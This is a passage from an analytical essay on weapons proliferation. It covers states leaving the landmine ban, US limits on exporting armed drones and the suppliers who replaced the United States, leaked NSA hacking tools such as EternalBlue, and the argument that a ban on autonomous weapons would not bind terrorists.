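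Some of these governments had recently heard different advice from their own military commanders. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawing from the convention and said that far more efficient weapons were available. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's armed forces told a parliamentary committee that there was no current need to leave. Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in October 2024 in urging every state to join the convention, but gave notice of its own withdrawal nine months later.

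In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Polish member of parliament Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska justified the withdrawal by saying that mines would appear on Polish soil in any war, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. This is an example of the demand route, in which Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022 and its neighbours have responded by wanting their own. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, more than a quarter of the number that all the convention's members have destroyed, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

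Members of the mine ban treaty cannot withdraw while at war, so Ukraine told the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it would instead suspend the treaty during the war. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances, because Ukraine had signed the treaty relying on the 1994 pledge to respect its borders.

The campaign answers that the convention bans mines "under any circumstances", including in wars that someone else started. The campaign seems to have the better legal argument, since a rule against leaving in wartime would be pointless if members could suspend the treaty instead. But this means an invaded country must give up a weapon that the invader uses freely. Ukraine had already requested and received American anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce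 ban* (2025). It now also makes its own, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

### Whether others followed

No other member has withdrawn so far, and Lebanon has joined during a conflict. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined in 2025, but the Marshall Islands did so six days before the four defence ministers made their recommendation, so it was not reacting to them.

Ukraine announced its suspension three weeks after the Baltic states gave formal notice. Their example may have made the announcement easier, but Ukraine had acquired mines before any of them moved to leave. Ukraine's influence on Poland is clearer, since Polish politicians used Ukraine's experience to argue for withdrawal.

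In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border. Both are members of the convention. Cambodia denied it, but a mine expert based in Britain judged from pictures that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Nothing but timing connects the incident to events in Europe. Cambodia's denial suggests that its government still thought using mines would be embarrassing, and Thailand pursued the matter through the convention's complaints procedure.

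There is no sign yet that the withdrawals have influenced armed groups. The lull in new promises began in January 2024, more than a year before anyone announced a withdrawal. In Colombia, the database recorded 788 incidents in the first seven months of 2025, a monthly rate about a third higher than in 2024, but the country's own fighting is a much more likely explanation than Poland's decision to withdraw. The rise in worldwide casualties in 2025 is not evidence about the withdrawals either, because the first of them took effect in the last week of the year.

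The withdrawals could still do damage by showing governments that leaving has few consequences. At least 22 members expressed concern, as did the United Nations secretary-general, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction of other members and key stakeholders "relatively muted". Any effect on supply will take longer to appear. Polish factories may begin production at the end of 2026, and armed groups could obtain the new mines only if somebody later sold, lost or failed to guard them.

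## Limits on drone exports and the suppliers who replaced the United States

Unlike the governments that joined the mine ban, which gave up mines themselves, the United States carried out thousands of strikes with armed drones while refusing to sell them to many of the governments that asked. Its refusals could hardly set an example, so any effect they had on other countries must have come from restricting the supply of drones.

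### A missile rule applied to aircraft

The refusals followed from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its 35 current members each apply shared guidelines through their own laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Category I contains the most sensitive items, including complete drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports and approve them only on "rare occasions". They have more freedom to approve exports of the less sensitive items in Category II.

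Drones came under a missile rule because of how they were used in 1987. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann explain in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (November 2020) that most drones then either flew one way to test the accuracy of missiles or made very short surveillance flights. The later American Predator and Reaper stay in the air for many hours and return to base, as aircraft do.

Washington loosened the policy in stages. In 2015 the Obama administration clarified that buyers of military drones had to obey international law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. From 2017 American officials tried to persuade the other MTCR members to relax the guidelines for slower drones. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone and began treating selected Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Weapons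 manufacturers had lobbied for faster exports for years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. President Biden kept the change. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it does those of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an official who said this would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

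Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that if the rule for drones were relaxed, members might later use the same reasoning to relax controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies are also using more often. That would be a serious drawback of selling more Reapers, though nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

### What the refused buyers did

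The United States refused requests for armed drones from Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all four bought Chinese ones, according to Horowitz and his co-authors. Iraq used one against Islamic State at Ramadi in 2015, and a former American fighter pilot quoted in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) was "shocked" to learn of it. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over about a decade, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*.

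China and Israel, both large drone exporters, do not belong to the MTCR. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines and claims that the drones it exports fall just short of Category I, although the Congressional Research Service notes press and expert reports that it has exported Category I drones. Thomas Callender complains that a ban on autonomous weapons would bind only lawful nations. His complaint fits the MTCR fairly well, since its members accepted limits that two of their main competitors did not.

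Turkey is a member, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, is lighter than a Reaper and has a shorter range, so looser rules apply. These rules allowed Turkey to supply it to Ukraine, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αναθεωρεί την πυραυλική συνθήκη του 1987*. The United Arab Emirates received TB2s in 2022, and Saudi Arabia agreed in 2023 to buy a larger Turkish model, the Akinci. Both purchases came after Washington had loosened its policy, so American refusal cannot be the whole explanation. Saudi Arabia also wanted domestic production, which its deal included.

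The United States also tried to get other exporters to accept common standards. In 2016, 53 countries supported the idea and agreed to begin talks. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* reports that the talks, which China never joined, "bore no fruit".

### Which states acquired armed drones

Before 2011 only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in the same period. The other six countries obtained theirs without either supplier.

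Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) examined this pattern statistically in *Who's prone to drone?*, using a dataset they built covering 1994 to 2019. Threats such as terrorism partly explained which countries pursued or obtained armed drones, and states that sought status were also more likely to pursue them. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain the drones. Horowitz and his co-authors put the difference in acquisition at more than eightfold. They attribute the change to China's entry into the market, because Chinese sellers ask few questions about how a buyer will use the weapon and non-democracies had the most trouble buying elsewhere.

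The result for the early period is weak evidence because only three countries had armed drones by 2010, so any effect of regime type on acquisition would have been very hard to detect. The later result is more persuasive. Armed drones also became cheaper and more familiar after 2010, but those changes should have helped democracies too, so they do not easily explain such a large gap.

The study supports a claim about Chinese supply, but it does not show that American refusal caused the gap. If the United States had sold freely to democracies alone, more democracies might have had armed drones by 2019, but the non-democracies would still have bought from China.

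The finding about status suggests that American decisions also affected demand. Governments that want to look like serious military powers copy what those powers own. The United States did more than any other country to make armed drones look important, through its air force's use of them, even as its diplomats refused to sell them.

### Delay, quality and control

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, concluded in *Proliferated Drones* that American restrictions had "not significantly slowed drone proliferation", because buyers could go to China or Israel. That is probably right for the years after 2011 but less convincing for the decade before. The United States first used an armed drone in combat in 2001, and for about ten years hardly anyone else had one. Weak demand and the difficulty of building armed drones must explain some of that delay, but a country that wanted a large one in 2007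 had almost nowhere to buy it, and would have had one years sooner if the United States had been willing to sell.

The delay for Iraq was much shorter. Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, and Iraq was using a Chinese drone by the end of 2015. If its need began with the fall of Mosul, the American refusal delayed Iraq by a year and a half at most.

Buyers that the United States refused seem to have ended up with somewhat worse drones. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. In the spring of 2025 Saudi Arabia asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones, although it had owned Chinese drones for years. Governments do not usually spend that much to replace something that works equally well, though Riyadh may also have wanted to please President Trump, who was collecting large arms deals at the time. For many buyers the difference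 in quality hardly mattered. Horowitz and his co-authors point out that even good drones of this type are fairly easy to shoot down once an enemy detects them. They are most useful against opponents with poor air defences, where a worse drone will often do.

When buyers turned to other suppliers, the United States lost control over how they used their drones. It can stop supplying spare parts and ammunition to a country that breaks its conditions, and at one point even France needed American permission to arm its Reapers. It had no such control over the Chinese drones that the United Arab Emirates flew in Yemen and Libya. The loss was smaller than it might seem, because Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also bombed Yemen with American aircraft and bombs, and American conditions did little to stop strikes that killed civilians.

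The MTCR was apparently not the only obstacle to American exports, since the change of July 2020 did not soon bring Reapers to the governments that had bought drones elsewhere. The Trump administration quickly approved sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, but in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed only France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as recipients of American Category I drones. Large arms sales take years, and buyers who have trained crews on Turkish or Chinese aircraft have less reason to switch. Meanwhile, Cole (2025), in *Armed Drone Proliferation*, counted 48 states operating large armed drones.

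Withholding a weapon has a lasting effect only where substitutes are few or clearly inferior. When the United States was almost the only country able to sell a large armed drone, its refusal could prevent a buyer from getting one. After China began exporting them, a US refusal mostly affected which country's drone the buyer flew. A government that withholds a weapon also has to expect new suppliers to appear, because unmet demand gives others an incentive to produce it.

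### How armed groups got drones

We can learn little from this about armed groups. A Reaper needs a runway, a trained crew and usually a satellite link, so few groups could have used one even if the United States had sold them to any buyer. Armed groups got their drones from sponsors or bought them in shops.

Iran is the main sponsor of armed groups that use drones. Hezbollah flew an Iranian-made drone over northern Israel in 2004, and United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that one of the Houthis' attack drones was nearly identical to an Iranian model. There was no obvious way to prevent this through American export policy, since the United States had refused to sell Iran weapons for decades. The United States did help Iran accidentally, because Iran captured an American stealth drone in 2011 and later built aircraft that resembled it. Fear of such losses is part of the reason the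 United States has not given Ukraine large drones.

*The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption*, a statistical study of 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019, confirms that Iranian sponsorship made a group more likely to have drones. But ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Groups that attacked often or took part in the drug trade were also more likely to pursue drones. Ties between groups can also spread what a sponsor supplies, whether or not the sponsor chose the recipients. ADF Magazine, which the U.S. military's Africa Command publishes, reports that the Houthis, whom Iran has supplied, are now helping al-Shabaab and the Somali branch of Islamic State to develop drones.

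Other groups began with *quadcopters*, small four-rotor drones sold to photographers and hobbyists. Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters with a booby-trapped drone in October 2016, and within months it was dropping grenades from quadcopters over Mosul. DJI, a Chinese company, made many of these quadcopters. In 2017 it changed its software so that its drones would not fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but owners could get around such limits.

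Estimates of how many groups have drones differ widely. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the number that had carried out at least one drone attack at six in 2018 and 91 in 2023. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 that did so in the five years to 2025. ACLED's figure is cumulative and includes militias, gangs and cartels. Myanmar's many small militias probably account for a good part of it.

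ACLED's figures suggest that the spread of attack drones to new groups may have slowed, although ACLED says the number of groups using them has grown exponentially since 2020. Of the 469 groups, 58 first used drones in an attack in 2025. The other 411 started earlier, and must have done so at an average of roughly 100 a year, because very few groups had attack drones before 2020.

Even so, drone attacks have continued to increase in some places. ACLED recorded one in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years. In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Two groups based in Mali carried out more than half of them.

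### Lessons from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a plausible cause of these increases. Both armies use huge numbers of cheap drones, and videos of their strikes are widespread online. One common type is the *first-person-view drone*, which a pilot steers by live video from its camera and crashes into the target. Daily Maverick (2025), an article by the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, calls the war a source of inspiration for African armed groups. It cites Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, in which Ukraine said it had used 117 drones smuggled into Russia months earlier.

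There is some evidence of imitation. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, describes how armed groups across Africa have moved from using drones for surveillance to using them for attacks, and shows a first-person-view strike by a Malian rebel group. The rebels may have had direct help as well as videos to learn from. Mali broke off relations with Ukraine in August 2024, after a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman hinted that rebels there had received useful information. Ukraine denied helping them. Former Colombian soldiers have also fought for Ukraine in large numbers, and some of their experience has probably reached Colombia.

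But armed groups were using drones well before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Islamic State had used them more than five years earlier, and the Houthis had built a substantial drone force with Iranian help. More than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups still take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Groups there had the least need to learn from Ukraine. The timing in Colombia and Mali is more consistent with groups copying Ukraine, but cheaper parts would produce the same pattern, and nobody seems to have asked the fighters where they learned to use drones.

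Armed groups learned almost nothing from American decisions about exporting Reapers, and they have most likely learned more from the war in Ukraine. The war probably mattered mainly because groups that already had quadcopters, or could easily buy them, learned a better way to attack with them. Ukraine could not have kept that method from them without giving up a weapon it needed to survive.

### The controls that remain

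Until January 2026, American exporters needed a licence to send even some modest civilian drones, including any that could fly for an hour, to most countries. In *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed this requirement for sales to many partner countries. The bureau expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year as a result. Such a small number in a worldwide market suggests that the old rule could have done little to keep these drones from anyone.

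A second rule, which took effect on 13 August, removed most licence requirements for civilian drones that fly for less than three hours and have a range below 300 kilometres. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the bureau reasoned that universities and open-source communities already teach people to build drones with more than an hour's endurance, so the controls were ineffective and mainly burdened American companies. The bureau kept controls on sales to military users in countries such as China and Russia.

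The bureau also kept stricter controls on cheap drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments. According to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*, it did so because an adversary could buy the drone and remove the equipment. These controls make sense if the equipment is hard to get elsewhere. But on the same day, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported drones with thermal cameras, so foreign companies evidently sell those too, though perhaps with worse cameras than the ones the bureau controls.

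## State hacking tools that others copied or stole

Iran needed years to imitate the American drone it captured. Someone who gets a copy of a hacking tool can use it much sooner, without a factory or a runway. So if copying or stealing a state's weapons ever makes much difference to what others acquire, it should do so with hacking tools. The debate centers on two episodes, the computer attacks on Iran around 2010 and the 2017 leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications.

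### Copies and patches

Some programming mistakes let an outsider take control of a computer. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of such a flaw, and a *patch* is a correction that the software's maker sends to users. Security researchers call a flaw with no patch a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), two researchers at RAND, explain in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep their software up to date, since older flaws are enough against those that don't.

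Copying an exploit costs nothing, and the owner keeps the original, so it may not notice a theft. It can't get the copies back. Victims can sometimes obtain the exploit too, since it has to reach their computers to work. But the owner can tell the software's maker about the flaw. That makes every copy useless, including the owner's, on any computer whose user installs the patch. (Thieves could copy an AI model just as cheaply, and no patch would spoil it.)

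Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, according to Fortune (2017). The comparison understates the NSA's loss in one respect, because a stolen tool can be used repeatedly and a missile only once. It also slightly overstates the loss, because targets who are warned can fix the flaws the tools exploit, while a warning would not disarm a missile.

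### Stuxnet and Iran's response

Stuxnet was a *worm*, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It used four zero-days in Microsoft software and had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by the time security researchers discovered it in 2010. The Hill's *Snowden file* puts the loss at nearly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Most specialists think the United States and Israel launched it together, though neither has admitted responsibility. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) treats their joint role as established, but the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told PRI (2015) that "we still don't really know who launched Stuxnet".

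The main evidence that Iran learned from such attacks is *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret NSA briefing from April 2013 that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked. Officials wrote it to prepare the agency's director for talks with GCHQ, its British counterpart, and described two Iranian campaigns that began in August 2012. In one, Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic. In the other, it destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The NSA had not seen Iran carry out a destructive attack of that kind before.

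The officials noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012, and concluded that Iran had shown a "clear ability to learn" from others. Meister's *Wie man in den Wald ruft* quotes a stronger reading by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who wrote that Western attacks had enabled Iran to improve by studying and replicating them. The briefing supports only part of this. It never mentions Stuxnet by name, as Engadget's *NSA leaks suggest Iran learned cyberwarfare from US attacks* (2015) points out. Its one example is the April 2012 attack, which it does not attribute to anyone, and it does not claim that Iran reused anybody's code.

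The briefing is better evidence about motive. Intercepted communications indicated that the attacks on banks were retaliation for "Western activities" against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. This is a clear case of the demand route, although "Western activities" could also include sanctions and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists.

Even if it had never been attacked, Iran would probably have had capable hackers within a few years, and the attacks on it probably gave it a reason to use them sooner and more destructively. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army hijacked Twitter's home page in December 2009, about six months before anyone discovered Stuxnet. The government also wanted to watch the protesters who had filled the streets after that year's disputed election. The attacks on banks flooded their websites with traffic, which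 takes little skill, so Iran did not need to learn the method from another state. The Aramco attack is harder to separate from foreign example, since it came only four months after a similar attack on Iran.

Anyone deciding whether to launch another Stuxnet should take that into account. According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, the foreign-policy writer David Rothkopf thought American officials saw cyberweapons as so cheap that "we can't afford not to use them". The banks and Aramco suffered some of the consequences. But the alternative to sabotage may have been air strikes, which would have given Iran a greater grievance.

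### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Iran may have learned from the attacks on it, but North Korea and Russia directly used an American tool, EternalBlue. The NSA had built it to exploit a flaw it found in Microsoft Windows. The agency used the tool for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. Former employees recalled that some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about.

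An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began leaking the agency's tools in summer 2016. Task & Purpose reports that the material came from Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken classified files home for more than 20 years. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping such files, but prosecutors never charged him with passing them on.

After the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, a date confirmed in a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team for EU institutions. Users had a month to update before the leak and another four weeks before the first big attack. But NSA officials had failed to tell the public how serious the flaw was, according to an Ars Technica article that Malware News reposted.

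WannaCry struck on 12 May, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It spread to at least 150 countries and, according to SC Magazine, infected more than 300,000 computers. British hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations. NotPetya followed on 27 June, as The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reported that day. It also demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It began in Ukraine with a corrupted update to accounting software and then crippled companies elsewhere, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, and the White House put NotPetya's total at about $10 billion.

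The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Both countries deny it.

North Korea seems to have gained far more from the leak than Russia did. It had used an earlier, nearly identical version of WannaCry in a few attacks between February and April 2017, but that version lacked EternalBlue, the leaked American exploit, and infected few computers. The version with EternalBlue spread around the world in a day. Few cases of proliferation offer a comparison this close to a controlled one. Russia's NotPetya also used EternalBlue, but it could spread with passwords stolen from infected machines too, so it could reach patched computers. It would have badly damaged Ukraine without EternalBlue, though it would probably have done less damage elsewhere.

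### Tools that escaped through use

Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a hacking group, which other researchers link to China, was using some of the NSA's tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 leak. The group's versions differed from the leaked ones, so they probably came from another source. According to CERT-EU's memo, nobody knows how the group got them.

Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* gives Symantec's explanation that the Buckeye hackers recovered tools someone had used against them. If so, better security at the NSA would not have prevented the loss, because using a tool on a capable opponent gives that opponent a chance to copy it. Eric Chien, a director at Symantec, told CBS News that his company had never seen such a case before and that nobody had noticed for two years.

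The damage from a copied tool depends heavily on who copies it. Buckeye did much less visible harm than WannaCry. It used the tools for spying, so it had the same reason as the NSA to keep a good exploit secret.

### A contractor's manager and an iPhone toolkit

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools. Over three years he stole eight exploit components meant only for the American government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under contracts that also paid him for continuing support. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

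Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Williams admitted that his thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The broker paid at most about a ninth of that. The American government has since sanctioned the broker, CyberScoop reports, but sanctions cannot recover the stolen components.

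A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of 23 iPhone exploits that had passed between several groups. In February 2025 Google's researchers found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of it. That summer suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites to empty cryptocurrency wallets. Underhill (2026), in *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*, puts the number of compromised phones in the thousands.

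Several clues suggest that Coruna is American. Its exploits contain long explanations in native English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, said it had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools others have attributed to the US government, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The security company Kaspersky found that part of the kit was an updated version of code from a 2023 spying campaign, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026).

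Nobody has shown that Williams sold the kit. How it leaked remains unclear, according to *TechCrunch*, as cited by Pixel Envy. Google's researchers could not trace the route either, though they suspected an active market in second-hand exploits.

Every user that Google observed was using old exploits. The first customer used a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024, more than a year earlier, and the kit did not work on up-to-date iPhones. Exploits that no longer work on updated phones are presumably cheaper, which may be how criminals got the kit. It still worked on thousands of phones whose owners had not updated them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. That suggests criminals had previously lacked a good substitute for the kit. Criminals may soon have more choice. Later in March, Google published a report on a second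 set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, which several groups had adopted, according to a listing of reports by Google Threat Intelligence Group.

### Would they have found the same flaws anyway?

Defenders of secrecy reply that attackers have plenty of other tools. Ablon and Bogart lend this some support, since they concluded that a serious attacker can nearly always get an affordable zero-day for any target. They also measured how often separate parties find the same flaw, using a group of exploit developers' data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws in a typical 90 days, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

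If the chance that an outsider discloses a given flaw is a constant 5.7% a year, the chance of disclosure within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. On that estimate, there was roughly a 75% chance that nobody else would have exposed the flaw behind EternalBlue while the NSA was using it. The chance that someone else would discover it may have been higher, because many people search Windows for flaws and BUSBY's data cannot show which flaws other governments had found and kept secret.

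A second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), examined more than 2,600 flaws and found higher rates. More than one party had independently discovered 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% of those in Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% of those in Android phones. An earlier version gave a range of 15% to 20% and suggested that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Critics noticed that many of the duplicate Chrome reports came from Google's own automatic testing. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier corrected this and withdrew the claim about the NSA, which they called a thought experiment.

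The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Herr and his colleagues looked at flaws reported to software makers, often by people who search the same popular programs in similar ways. Ablon and Bogart looked at a private collection, which is probably closer to what an intelligence agency holds. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, found that people rediscover severe flaws more often than minor ones.

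Rediscovery rates are only part of the answer, because an attacker can use a different flaw. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap in their data. Flaws may be so plentiful that searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one protects users only modestly. Or they may be very hard to find, in which case a secret flaw is fairly safe from rediscovery. Both explanations seem to favour keeping flaws secret, but a low rediscovery rate is reassuring only if the owner can keep the secret, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue. A thief also gains much more by stealing a flaw that is hard to find. North Korea, as far as anyone knows, had stolen or bought nothing comparable to EternalBlue before the leak, and its hackers had been attacking with weaker methods.

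AI tools are changing these rates. Greg KH (2026), who maintains the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, that different groups were reporting the same flaws within days of each other. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated there that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security flaws are reported more than once. Linux creator Linus Torvalds blamed duplicate reports on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a flaw that developers had planned to keep secret until patches were ready on 12 May 2026, but that an unrelated party revealed on 7 May.

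These are developers' impressions of flaws that AI tools find, and flaws that are harder to find may stay hidden for years. Still, a government can no longer rely on figures from 2017 when it estimates how long a secret will last. A leak will also matter less if attackers can find the flaw themselves. But Bagnall adds that AI tools make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch, so people who update slowly face more danger even when a flaw is disclosed responsibly.

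### Deciding which flaws to disclose

The American government makes these decisions through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it, and officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for intelligence and military use. In a 2017 talk, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon listed the interests these officials must weigh: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with international partners. The White House published the rules in November 2017, less than five months after NotPetya. The rules require officials to reconsider every year any flaws they have kept.

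The process is only useful if agencies submit their most valuable software flaws. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA used the process for EternalBlue only when it could no longer prevent the leak. Its reluctance is understandable, since disclosing the flaw would have ended a very productive source of intelligence. But the officials making the decision were the ones who valued that intelligence, while hospitals and shipping companies bore most of the risk.

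The Intercept (2017) explains that a low rediscovery rate can help a government justify keeping a flaw secret. Trey Herr estimated a higher rate and told CyberScoop that agencies should therefore keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. Officials should also consider how likely someone is to steal the exploit or capture it in use, and how much harm it could do in other hands. Some NSA staff realised that EternalBlue could do a lot of harm if others obtained it. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw two or three years earlier, far fewer computers would have lacked the patch by May 2017.

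States could also disclose flaws to each other. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a system in which states submit scrambled descriptions of the flaws they hold and learn which ones they share without revealing the rest. When two rivals know the same flaw, neither has an exclusive advantage and both are exposed, so each has a reason to get it fixed. But a state could withhold its most valuable flaws, and if states' stockpiles overlap as little as BUSBY's did with public discoveries, there would be few shared flaws to fix.

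## The claim that a ban on autonomous weapons would not bind terrorists

Much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software, which people can copy as easily as they copied the NSA's hacking tools. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon* selects a target and attacks it without a further human decision. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The definition is still disputed. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means while the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons.

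Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for about 13 years, and throughout that time opponents of a ban have said that terrorists would ignore it.

### The 2015 exchange

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers soon signed it, according to Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the letter and defended it in The Conversation.

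The signatories argued that if one major power developed such weapons, others would race to catch up. The weapons need no rare material like enriched uranium, so factories would make them cheaply and in huge numbers. The signatories predicted that some would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They called the weapons the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, after the Soviet rifle.

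Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, replied in IEEE Spectrum that no letter or treaty could prevent people from building armed autonomous robots, because the technology was too easy to get. He wanted engineers to work on making the robots behave ethically. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, added that terrorists would not respect an agreement and that states would carry on in secret because they feared each other.

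Walsh, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered Ackerman together. They worried less about what one person could build at home than about what an arms industry would produce after years of competition. They argued that a ban could stop the industry even if it could not stop every hobbyist.

Walsh also replied to Jai Galliott, a philosopher who had called United Nations bans virtually useless. Walsh's list of successful bans includes biological weapons, although the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme around the time it signed that ban. Blinding lasers are a better example. China and the United States had both developed them before the ban took effect in 1998, and Walsh wrote in 2015 that nobody was using them on any battlefield. Terrorists don't seem to have taken them up either, though shops sell lasers strong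 enough to damage an eye. But terrorists may prefer bombs anyway, and armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers.

### Testing the objection

Ackerman and Wallace's objection, in the form that later writers gave it, has four steps:

1. Terrorists ignore treaties.
2. They can build autonomous weapons from civilian parts.
3. A ban therefore binds only law-abiding states.
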